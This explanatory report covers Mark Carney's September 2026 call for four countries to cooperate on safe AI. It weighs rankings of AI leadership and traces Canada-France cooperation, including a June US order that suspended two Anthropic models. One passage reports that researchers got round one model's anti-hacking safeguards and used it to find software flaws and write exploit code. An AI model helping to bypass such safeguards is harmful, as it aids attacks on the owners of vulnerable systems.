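# Carney's call for the United States, China, France and Canada to cooperate on AI, September 2026

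## What happened at Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, and what did Carney say about AI?

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, said that France, Canada, China and the United States were at the forefront of artificial intelligence (AI) and had to work together so that it is "safe and effective". He was speaking beside Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, on Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a small French archipelago off the coast of Newfoundland. The visit was mostly about energy, space, Canada's ties with Europe, and US president Donald Trump's threats against Canadian independence.

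Carney's call for the four countries to cooperate was only a sentence or two long, but his choice of countries was unusual. He grouped the United States and China, the two main rivals in AI, with two much smaller powers, France and Canada, during an open dispute with Washington.

Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, spent most of his career outside politics. He became Canada's twenty-fourth prime minister in March 2025, after becoming leader of the Liberal Party. Macron has been president of France since 2017.

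### The islands and the day's programme

Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, home to about 5,800 people, lies about 20 kilometres from Newfoundland and 4,300 kilometres from mainland France. The islands are what remains of the vast territories France once controlled in what are now Canada and the United States. The end of the cod-fishing boom still hurts the local economy. The Swiss news agency ATS, in Blick's *Macron et Carney défient les menaces de Trump* (2026), described an archipelago with a high cost of living, a declining population and rising sea levels.

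Macron arrived on the evening of Saturday 19 September for a three-day stay on his way to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. His first business was the village of Miquelon. Its roughly 600 residents are due to move a kilometre and a half away to escape the water, though some don't want to go. Macron met two of the first families to build new houses, only about ten of which were up by then. He promised to speed up the next phase, which local officials expect to cost 25 million euros. By the end of that phase, in 2033, half of the villagers should have moved.

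Carney flew in on Sunday, around midday according to ATS. Macron met him at the foot of the aircraft steps, where they shook hands and shared a long embrace. Both then posted videos of the greeting on X. Macron wrote that the two countries affirmed "our sovereignty, our freedom to decide", and Carney wrote "Good to see you, my friend" in English and French. Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported these exchanges in The New Indian Express' *France's Macron, Canada's Carney announce closer ties* (2026).

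The leaders then had a working lunch and held a joint press appearance in Saint-Pierre, the islands' capital, where Carney made the four-country call. They also laid wreaths for the islanders who had fought for Free France, the movement that kept fighting Germany after the French surrender of 1940. Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon joined it in 1941. The ceremony seems to have been the last event, because Carney's office placed it after the talks and ATS had expected the leaders to speak to the press right after lunch.

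Accounts differ slightly on why the visit was historic. ATS called Carney the first Canadian head of government to set foot in Saint-Pierre. The Canadian government said only that it was the first official visit by a Canadian prime minister. La Presse Canadienne, Canada's national news agency, likewise called it the first official visit by a sitting prime minister in L'Écho de Laval's *Rencontre Carney-Macron à Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, sous le signe de l'unité* (2026). The narrower claim is safer because it would hold even if an earlier prime minister had visited privately. La Presse Canadienne also said in advance that the meeting would be essentially symbolic.

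### The dispute with Washington

The symbolism was aimed at Trump. He had repeatedly talked of making Canada the 51st US state, which Ottawa flatly rejected, and had backed the talk with tariffs and demands for economic concessions. According to the Associated Press (AP) in *Macron and Carney to hold talks...* (ABC News, 2026), this pressure was why the Canadian government was trying to depend less on the United States and more on Europe.

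On Monday 14 September, six days before the meeting, Trump posted a map of North America on social media with the US flag spread across Canada, Greenland, Mexico, Iceland and much of Central America and the Caribbean. The flag also covered several French territories, including Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon. Macron responded to the map when he landed on Saturday, declaring that the islands were French and dismissing the "strange ideas" behind it. At Sunday's press appearance, he described Canada and France as "two great, independent nations who want to remain so".

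However, Trump had just announced a deal on Greenland, which he had threatened for months to seize. The deal would enlarge the US military presence there and leave the island under Danish control. Macron welcomed it on Saturday, saying it eased tensions.

The European Union (EU) had offered to make Canada its first "associate member", and Carney had embraced the idea only days before he flew to Saint-Pierre. In his view, closer ties with Europe would ensure that no country could control Canada's markets or undermine its sovereignty. He has called Canada "the most European of non-European countries". The agencies disagree about where he had been. AFP reported in English that he was returning from a successful visit to Brussels, while ATS reported that he was in Strasbourg on Thursday 17 September. Trump reacted angrily to Canada's move towards the EU and promised sanctions.

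The four-country call is harder to interpret than its wording suggests, because Carney spent that week arguing that Canada must free itself from American leverage and then asked for American cooperation on one of the United States' most valuable technologies. His prepared remarks for the day linked AI to sovereignty. He said that a country today needs more than the ability to feed, fuel and defend itself; it also needs "secure access to AI", semiconductors, critical minerals, payment systems and vaccines, among other things. The News International's *Canada and France deepen ties on defence, AI, space and critical minerals* (2026) quotes this passage but does not mention the four-country call.

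The two positions are compatible, since a government can want a supply of AI that no foreign power can cut off and also want the countries that build the strongest systems to agree on how to keep them safe. But they call for different partners. France and the EU can help Canada with supply. A safety agreement would do little without the United States and China, which is presumably why Carney named them even though the rest of the day was about independence from the United States.

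### What the two governments agreed

The fullest list of results is in the Canadian government's own short summary of the meeting, *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2026), which the Prime Minister's office published the same day.

Carney and Macron gave their most definite instruction on space, directing their space agencies, defence ministries and industries to build and share infrastructure, including launch systems and the ground stations that control spacecraft and receive their data. They also agreed to work together more closely on defence, without naming a programme or a sum of money, and on aerospace and fighting wildfires.

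War in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies and pushed up prices, and Macron said on arrival that he wanted agreements to bring more Canadian liquefied natural gas to Europe's Atlantic coast. The readout records only that the leaders would strengthen cooperation on energy security, with no mention of a contract or a volume of gas.

The leaders welcomed a partnership between the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and its French counterpart, CCI France. They also set new priorities for the Regional Joint Cooperation Commission, through which the islands and Atlantic Canada already work together. These are economic integration and more varied trade, the energy transition, climate resilience with early warning systems, and cross-border security. Macron told reporters that the two countries would seek closer ties on fishing, security and energy, but the Canadian summary doesn't mention fishing,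 even though the archipelago lived off cod for generations.

These results are modest, and La Presse Canadienne's advance description of the meeting was largely accurate. Still, specific bodies are responsible for several of them. The space agencies have an order to carry out, the chambers of commerce have a partnership to run, and the commission has four subjects to work on.

### The words of the four-country call

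Nothing in the advance publicity pointed to a statement on AI. Carney's office had announced talks on aerospace, energy, critical minerals and advanced technologies, and the examples AP reported were quantum computing, satellites and supercomputing.

Three press accounts report Carney's call for cooperation. AFP's English report paraphrases it in one sentence, saying that Carney proposed that the four countries work together on AI. AFP's Portuguese service ran a separate story on it, Estado de Minas' *França, Canadá, EUA e China devem "unir forças" por uma IA "segura"* (2026), which quotes Carney directly. Nine days later, the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, also quoted him in *加拿大跻身“AI前沿四国”？* (2026), a commentary whose title means "Has Canada joined the 'four countries of the AI frontier'?" The readout also includes a version of the call, attributed to both leaders.

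| Account | How it describes the leading countries | What they should do | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP in The New Indian Express, English | Names the four, without a ranking | Work together on AI | None given |
| AFP in Estado de Minas, Portuguese | Four nations "at the vanguard of AI" | Join forces to ensure "adequate regulation" | AI that is "safe and effective" |
| Sputnik, Chinese | The "only four countries" at the forefront of AI development | Work together to set up a "right framework" | AI that is "safe and effective" |
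| Prime Minister of Canada, English readout | "Leading nations", with only Canada and France named | Collaborate | None given |

All three press accounts name the same four countries and report the same proposal to work together, so the core of the statement is secure. The Portuguese *segura e eficaz* and the Chinese 安全有效 both mean "safe and effective", so Carney almost certainly used those words or something close to them. By including "effective", he was asking for AI that works well in addition to doing no harm, which a government that wants faster adoption could support as easily as one that wants tighter limits.

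The quotations of Carney's sentence differ in the middle. AFP's Portuguese version has *regulamentação adequada* (adequate regulation), while Sputnik's Chinese version has 正确的框架 (a right or correct framework). Regulation normally means rules that bind companies, with some authority to enforce them. A framework can be much looser, such as voluntary standards, shared testing methods, or a regular meeting of officials. Whether Carney proposed that the four countries regulate AI jointly therefore depends on which word he used.

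Carney's exact wording is uncertain because neither the English nor the French reports from that day quote the sentence, and none of the accounts specifies which language he was speaking. He could have used either, since Canadian prime ministers routinely switch between the two in a single press appearance. AFP's account has the advantage of being published the same day, but AFP's own English report uses "work together" and does not mention regulation. Sputnik published later, to make an argument about Canada's ambitions, but that argument did not depend on the word "framework", and Sputnik had no obvious reason to soften the line.

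Both translators may have accurately translated the same phrase. If Carney said something like "the right regulatory framework", one could have kept the idea of regulation and the other the idea of a framework. The French word *encadrement* could have led to the same difference, because it covers both setting a framework and imposing rules. This is a guess that only a recording or transcript could confirm. Until then, it is fair to say that Carney called for cooperation on safe and effective AI, and to leave open how far he meant binding rules.

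A smaller discrepancy is whether Carney said that only four countries lead in AI. In Sputnik's version he did, which excludes Britain, Japan, South Korea and everyone else. AFP's Portuguese version places the four at the forefront without excluding others. The exclusive claim is much harder to defend, and it comes from one late translation.

Sputnik gives context that AFP leaves out. According to Sputnik, Carney had been going through the areas in which Canada and France would cooperate more closely, and then said that both countries recognised how deeply AI affects their people. The four-country sentence came next. If so, it would be a passing extension of the bilateral agenda more than the announcement of an initiative.

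### The official version, and Macron's part in it

The Canadian readout is more cautiously worded. According to it, Carney and Macron built on discussions at the June summit of the G7 (the group of seven large advanced economies) in Évian and stressed that the leading nations in AI, "of which Canada and France are two", must collaborate. Carney also stressed Canada's role as a reliable partner in the responsible development of new technologies. The readout does not name the United States or China, mention regulation or a framework, or include the phrase "safe and effective".

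Officials may have been retreating from what the prime minister had just told reporters. China is a delicate partner to name in a document about an alliance with Europe anchored in common values, and the United States was almost as delicate that week. But a readout summarises what two leaders discussed with each other, and Carney made the four-country call at the press appearance. He could have gone further in public than the two had over lunch, in which case the readout is accurate and the call was his alone.

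The wording fits either reading. Calling Canada and France "two" of the leading nations implies that there are others but doesn't say which or how many, so it doesn't exclude countries such as Britain or Japan.

Macron stood next to Carney, but his own position is less clear. According to the readout, both men said that leading AI nations must collaborate, but the press reports of 20 September contain neither a quote from Macron about AI nor any endorsement by him of Carney's list of four countries. At Évian in June, he had called for governments to "better regulate" AI and warned against a failure of cooperation between democracies, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026). On 25 September, after meeting Pope Leo XIV in Paris, he argued for an "international organisation" for AI, as AFP reported in Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). Both statements are close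 to Carney's in spirit, but neither shows that Macron endorsed the list on the day, and the June warning was about democracies, while Carney's list includes China.

### What the call left out

As far as the press accounts and the readout show, Carney did not propose a text for the four governments to sign, name an institution to host their cooperation, set a date for a first meeting, or announce an invitation to Washington or Beijing. The accounts also do not record him naming a particular danger from AI or a type of system that the cooperation should cover. In September he also called for a global technology stability body, an international institution to oversee AI, but the accounts of his remarks on the islands do not mention it.

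Carney and Macron gave orders to their own agencies and ministries on space infrastructure, but on AI they stated a principle. The governments whose agreement mattered most were not present. The two leaders could still have directed their own officials to start talking to each other about AI safety, but the readout includes no such instruction.

They did agree to continue their discussions within days at the General Assembly in New York, which both were already due to attend. The readout lists no subjects for those talks.

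## Are the United States, China, France and Canada the four leaders in AI?

On most measures, they are not. The United States and China lead in models, computing power and research, usually by a wide margin. France and Canada are in the group behind them, along with Britain, South Korea, Germany, Japan, India and a few others. Which of these countries ranks third depends on the measure.

Carney's list matches one 2026 ranking, an index from Fudan University in Shanghai that ranks the United States, China, France and Canada as the top four, in that order. But only a quarter of the score depends on how much AI countries can build. The rest depends on how responsibly they govern AI, how widely they share it and how sustainably they develop it.

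### The strongest models

The simplest test is which countries build the best models. *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes the 2026 edition of the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). It describes a race between the United States and China that doesn't include France or Canada. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. In March 2026, the top model from Anthropic, an American company, was ahead by 2.7%.

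Counts of notable AI models show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counted 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong had one each. The Chinese company Alibaba had 11, more than South Korea and those four places combined. The counts use a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which selects models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited.

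These counts are rough. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and a model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. Britain's single entry looks low for the country where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Stanford HAI's tally of organisations puts DeepMind's research under Google, and if the national count does something similar, it credits some British work to the United States. Correcting for this would still not close a gap of 50 to 1.

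The French and Canadian claims rest largely on two companies, Mistral AI and Cohere. Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Cohere started in Toronto in 2019, and one of its founders, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both companies train their own large language models, such as Mistral Large and Cohere's Command models.

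Neither Mistral nor Cohere is among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. The last five on the list have one notable model each, so either company could have had one and still been left off. The two companies show that France and Canada can train large models at home, which most countries can't, but not that either country competes with the United States or China at the highest level.

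### Computing power and money

Training and running large models takes enormous amounts of compute. Stanford HAI put the world's total AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. A world map in the online version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows China second, with relatively high numbers also in Canada, Russia, Australia, Brazil and parts of Europe. However, a count of data centres doesn't distinguish small server halls from giant training sites, so Canada's relatively high number is weak evidence of its strength in AI.

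On 14 September 2026, six days before Carney spoke, the chief executive of the Canadian telecoms company Bell announced the expansion of an AI data centre in Saskatchewan to 1.2 gigawatts, for a total investment of more than 50 billion Canadian dollars, according to Sputnik. The site's capacity would equal about 4% of the 29.6 gigawatts that AI data centres had worldwide in 2025. This is a large share for one site, although the world total will have grown by the time Bell finishes it.

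In France, investors pledged 93 billion euros at the government's "Choose France" summit in June 2026, mostly for AI and data centres. Macron also announced 1.55 billion euros of public money for quantum technology and semiconductors. Investment pledges can take years to lead to working computers, and some never do.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so none of Carney's four countries leads in making them. However, TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025.

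The gap in private investment is even wider than the gap in models. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the AI Index, put private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. California alone attracted $218 billion. By this measure alone, the United States would be the only leader, far ahead of every other country, though the measure understates China's effort because it leaves out state money.

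Macron himself has said that Europe needs to catch up. On 3 December 2026 he called for more public and private investment in AI. Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l'Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026) presented his appeal as a response to the United States and China.

### Research and people

China publishes the most AI papers, has the largest share of citations and receives the most patents, according to Stanford HAI. China had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. American patents have more impact, and the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per capita.

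Canada does much better on the influence of its average paper. The International Finance Forum (IFF, 2025), a Beijing organisation, ranked countries by combining average citations per paper with the average impact factor of the journals, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited. Switzerland came first and Canada second, followed by Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia. Neither China nor France made the top six, so the research measure that most favours Canada would produce a very different list of four. Such averages also favour small countries with a few strong research groups over large ones that publish many papers of all kinds.

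Canada's reputation in AI comes mainly from research in three cities. Geoffrey Hinton worked at the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal, and Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. Hinton and Bengio kept developing neural networks when most of the field had lost interest in them. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Each city now has an AI institute: the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton.

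Paris and its suburbs have the École normale supérieure, the École polytechnique and teams from Inria, the national institute for computer science. Their graduates in mathematics and computing are part of the reason Google and Meta opened AI laboratories in the city. Mistral's founders worked in those laboratories before starting the company.

But a country can produce the ideas and lose much of the industry. In 2013, Google bought the start-up that Hinton had formed with two students, one of whom, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Canada's pioneers are therefore better evidence of where modern AI came from than of who leads it in 2026.

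### The countries left out

South Korea has the strongest case for a place on the list. It produced five notable models in 2025, while France and Canada produced one each. LG AI Research produced four, as many as DeepSeek. Stanford HAI also found that South Korea has the most AI patents per person.

Britain's case rests more on money and institutions. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) added up European governments' AI contracts from 2013 to 2024. Britain committed $1.6 billion, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. In 2024 alone, Britain committed $454.4 million, more than France did in the whole period.

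Israel and the United Arab Emirates are harder to rank. The Israeli company AI21 Labs built the Jamba family of language models, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, built the Falcon family. Neither country appears in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models in 2025, but each has a developer that has trained large models at home, as Mistral has in France and Cohere has in Canada.

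General rankings of innovation don't help much in identifying the leaders in AI. The World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 index covers innovation of every kind in nearly 140 economies. Jin (2026), in *中国位居2026全球创新指数第十*, reported that South Korea came fourth, Britain sixth, China tenth, Canada 16th and the United Arab Emirates 25th. China ranked behind Finland and Denmark, which is a good reason not to use the index as a guide to AI.

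### Three indexes and their weights

A composite index combines many measures into one score. The United States and China usually take the top two places whichever measures the index includes and however it weights them, but the order of the countries below them can change completely with those choices.

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compared nine AI indexes and sorted them by whether they cover the supply of AI, the demand for it, or both. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, covers supply, while the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers demand, so a country could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

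Critics of Carney's claim have cited the Global AI Innovation Index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state research institute, compiles with Peking University. It scores 46 countries on 41 indicators under five headings: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. Liu (2026) reported the latest results in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The United States scored 78.44. China scored 60.49, 20.5 points ahead of third place.

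The third-placed country therefore scored about 40. Neither France nor Canada can have scored more than that, which is about half the American score. In the 2020 edition, according to the Chinese news site Dahe (2021), South Korea was third, Canada fourth and France tenth, with Germany, Britain, Singapore, Israel and Japan between Canada and France. The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows* reported that Britain had risen to third, with 36.6 points, by the edition before the latest one.

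Different weights would probably produce the same top two. China came second under all five headings, so France or Canada could overtake it only by coming first under a heading that carried a great deal of weight.

The weights matter much more further down the ranking, where a few points could decide which country comes third. Britain's score for venture investment in AI rose by nearly 35 points in the latest edition. That would add less than one point to its total if all 41 indicators counted equally, but about three and a half if venture investment made up a tenth of the index.

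The Fudan index shows the effect more clearly because its weights and many of its scores are public. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), or Global AI Governance Index, covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Capability means compute, algorithms and data. Responsibility includes taking part in international standards and having few AI incidents, and inclusiveness includes open models and aid to poorer countries. France scored 57.6, Canada 53.3 and Britain 52.1.

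| Index | How it combines its measures | United States | China | Third place | France and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Innovation Index 2026 (Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University) | 41 indicators under five headings | 78.44 | 60.49 | About 40 | No higher than about 40 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford University) | 42 indicators in eight areas, with weights from a panel of experts | 78.6 | 36.95 | India, 21.59 | Both below India |
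| Global AI Governance Index 2026 (Fudan University) | 37 indicators in four equal parts | 77.5 | 71.4 | France, 57.6 | Third and fourth |

The Stanford scores come from Convergence Now's *India Emerges as World's Third Most Competitive AI Power*, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) sets out the method. The American score is almost the same in all three indexes, but China's ranges from 47% of the American score in the Stanford tool to 77% in the innovation index and 92% in the governance index. Much of this variation comes from what the compilers chose to measure and how they weighted it.

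France's third place in the Fudan index owes a lot to its responsibility score of 79.7, the highest in the world. Without that quarter of the index, France's average would fall by more than seven points to about 50. China would lose about two points, and the American score would hardly change. Only the United States and China stood far above the rest on capability, where the United States scored 95.9 and the middle of the field was at about 22. The index groups France, Canada, Britain and Japan as countries with strong governance but limited capability.

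Canada's fourth place is fragile because it is only 1.2 points ahead of Britain. It came first in the world on one component of inclusiveness, which covers how openly a country's developers license their models, how many languages the models handle and how cheap they are to run. That component makes up a twelfth of the total score, and if Canada had scored 15 points lower on it, Britain would have come fourth.

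### The case for Carney's list

The best argument for including France and Canada is that they are among the few countries with companies that train their own large models. A government with such a company can draw on people who know how these systems work and how they fail. It can also regulate the developer directly, while most governments can only regulate how people use foreign models. That would make France and Canada more useful in safety talks than their share of the world's compute suggests.

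Canada's national AI strategy, "AI for All", which the department for innovation, science and economic development published in June 2026, makes a broader version of this argument. According to Sputnik's summary, the strategy cites Hinton, Bengio and Sutton and says Canada has one of the world's few frontier-model companies. It concludes that Canada is a global leader on the indicators that shape long-term competitiveness.

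Carney was less flattering when he launched the strategy, saying that Canada had been slow to adopt AI and that others could use the technology as a weapon against Canadians, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). A country can lead in AI research and still be slow to use the results, but a fear of foreign dominance fits poorly with a claim to be one of four leaders.

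The argument from home-grown companies also applies to other countries. South Korea has such companies and has produced more notable models than France and Canada combined, and Israel and the United Arab Emirates have trained large models too. The argument supports putting France and Canada among the leading countries, as the Canadian readout did, but not limiting the group to four.

### The objections

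Americans online mocked the claim almost at once. *No one believes Canada and France are relevant at all in AI* (Mark, 2026), posted on a market-news blog the day after the press appearance, listed only "USA, China." The post shares a social media comment and gives no figures, so it is evidence only that the claim was ridiculed.

Other commenters cited a ranking of countries by compute. According to Sputnik, it put the United States first, China second, Canada eighth and France tenth. Sputnik doesn't say who compiled the list or what it counts, so the exact places deserve little weight. If they are right, five countries rank between China and Canada, which contradicts the idea that these four are the only leaders. Eighth and tenth would still be respectable for countries the size of Canada and France.

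Li Ruiju, a professor at Xi'an University in China, argued that Canada's definition of the "frontier" is self-serving because it counts where basic research began and who has a voice in governance, but leaves out compute, data, capital and large model companies. She was speaking to Sputnik, which is owned by the Russian state, and Russia has an interest in making Western leaders look pretentious.

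The figures on models, compute and investment still support her main point. It is hard to find a measure of hard capability that puts France and Canada on a level with the United States and China. Her description of the Canadian definition also fits what "AI for All" emphasises, although the strategy cites a model company as well as researchers.

Li also offered three explanations for why Carney said it: he was flattering an ally by placing France alongside the superpowers, tying Canada and France together as middle powers that would have more influence over AI rules as a pair, and telling Canadian voters that their country was strong in technology. Her interpretation is plausible, but she cited no evidence of what Carney intended.

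A self-serving definition can still be reasonable, and Canada isn't alone in choosing measures that suit it. The Fudan researchers wrote that their four-part framework closely matches China's ideas about governing AI. China ranked first in the world on inclusiveness, one of the two parts they present as their original contribution.

Carney's four countries are the top four on the Fudan governance index, but not in the quality of their best models, the number of notable models, private investment, research output or, as far as the rankings show, compute. Canada alone has a strong claim on the average influence of its papers. For an agreement on AI safety, the most important of these measures is who builds the strongest models, because those systems are likely to carry the most serious new risks. The United States and China lead on that measure, and France and Canada would take part as smaller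 developers with expertise.

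## Why did Canada and France make AI cooperation a priority in 2026?

Canada and France had worked together on AI for years before 2026, mostly on research and shared principles. The subject became more urgent that year because they feared that a foreign government could cut them off from the best models, and that those models could cause accidents or help attackers, with damage across borders. Both fears became concrete in June, three days before a G7 summit in France, when the United States ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models.

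A country that fears losing access to AI wants to build its own quickly, while one that fears accidents and attacks wants every country to accept common limits. Carney has expressed both fears, but the four-country call makes most sense as a response to the second.

### From the 2024 declaration to Canada's G7 year

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, and they used their presidencies to launch the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body for research and policy. Its first two centres of expertise opened in Montreal and Paris. The partnership had 29 members by 26 September 2024, when Macron and Justin Trudeau, Carney's predecessor, issued a joint declaration on AI in Ottawa.

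The firmest commitment in Trudeau and Macron's declaration (Government of Canada, 2024) is to joint research, with a call for projects to be funded by public agencies in both countries. The two leaders also promised to cooperate on testing advanced models, through a Canadian AI Safety Institute that Ottawa was about to launch and a French national centre for AI evaluation. They wanted to widen access to compute and bring their AI rules closer together. Apart from the call for projects, these promises had no funding or dates attached. The declaration did not name the United States or China.

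Canada also agreed to co-chair the working group on global governance for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries and international bodies, including Canada, France and China, signed the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

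The statement was not binding, so Canada and France gave up little by signing it. It is still the closest precedent for Carney's four-country call. China, France and Canada had already agreed to its general language on AI, but the United States, which had the strongest models, had refused.

Carney became prime minister a month later and made his first official bilateral visit abroad to Paris. He and Macron discussed "responsible and safe" AI and launched a partnership on intelligence and security, according to the Canadian prime minister's summary of the meeting.

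When Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, the group's AI agenda was largely about using more AI, with safety as one concern among several. At the June summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, the leaders pledged to work together to guide the responsible development and adoption of AI. The aims listed in CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* begin with economic growth and better public services. Canada's presidency also produced a G7 work plan on energy and AI, which Island Social Trends (2025) described as a response to the growing demand for electricity from AI and data centres.

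At the Kananaskis summit, Carney and Macron also welcomed a memorandum of 13 June 2025 on exchanging more intelligence (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). When they spoke in December about the handover of the G7 presidency to France, they named AI as an area for cooperation, alongside critical minerals and energy. At the start of 2026, AI was therefore one of several areas in which the two countries worked together, and it did not stand out.

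### The American order of 12 June

When Carney launched the "AI for All" strategy on 4 June, he said that Canada relied too much on foreign suppliers (Newsday, 2026). *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) described the strategy as an attempt to find a path away from American technology. Eight days later, the US government gave Carney a much better example of the risks of dependence than any he had used at the launch.

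Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending their systems.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

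The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order deprived ordinary foreign users of a great deal while doing very little to hinder foreign attackers.

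The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 went first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the US government about malicious use of its models, to find and fix security weaknesses, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised to give US officials more early access to its most advanced models for testing. These commitments to the US government gave Canada and France no say over future controls.

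The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that Washington could cut off a product used around the world with one letter. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, quoted as the summit was ending, said that Europe, Canada and others could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

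Carney responded on 14 June in Westport, Ireland. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters, according to AP. He did not criticise the American decision. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong" if countries did not learn the lesson and diversify. He made the same argument about trade. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and he wants to double exports to other countries within a decade.

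### The agreement on classified information

Carney had come to Ireland from Paris, where he and Macron announced a General Security of Information Agreement on 12 June. They announced it many hours before the American order reached Anthropic at 11:21 p.m. Paris time, so it was not a reply to that order.

Once in force, the agreement will make it easier for Canada and France to exchange classified information on defence, space, aerospace, cybersecurity, AI and maritime systems, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). It should also help Canadian companies compete for French defence contracts. Carney told reporters that businesses in the two countries were doing more together in energy, defence, critical minerals and now AI (CFJC Today, *Carney announces new intelligence exchange agreement with France*, 2026).

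The agreement mainly serves defence and industry. It does not require either country to test, limit or share AI models. It could still matter for AI safety, because the most worrying findings about a model's ability to attack computer systems are often secret, and governments need a legal basis for sharing them. It adds to the channels for sensitive information that Canada and France gained through the intelligence partnership of March 2025 and the memorandum of that June. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the agreement.

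Carney also said that he and Macron had spent 45 minutes discussing AI that Friday night. Unless they talked very late, neither could have heard about the order yet. The two leaders were therefore already interested in AI when the American decision gave them an urgent case to take to the summit.

### What the G7 leaders agreed at Évian

The summit in Évian ran from 15 to 17 June. Canadian officials had warned that the leaders would issue separate statements on particular subjects instead of one long communiqué. Peter Boehm, a Canadian senator who had represented two prime ministers in G7 negotiations, thought Trump was a big part of the reason. Carney disagreed that the group had become a "G6 plus one", but he acknowledged that its members approached AI differently.

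On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with smaller companies including Cohere and Mistral. The theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". In September, Carney called for "safe and effective" AI, and he may have borrowed the phrase from the lunch. The Prime Minister of Canada's summary of the September meeting refers back to the Évian discussions, but the phrase is common, especially for medicines, so the match could be a coincidence.

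The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) proposes only cautious steps on AI, in part of one paragraph. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate" and identify good practice, and encouraged more contact between cybersecurity agencies. The United States accepted these measures, none of which limits what a company can train or release.

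The leaders may have made a stronger commitment. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reported that they unanimously agreed to share data and to develop impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. That wording does not appear in the growth statement. It could come from another of the summit's statements, possibly on a narrower subject such as protecting children online, so treating it as a general agreement on frontier AI would be risky.

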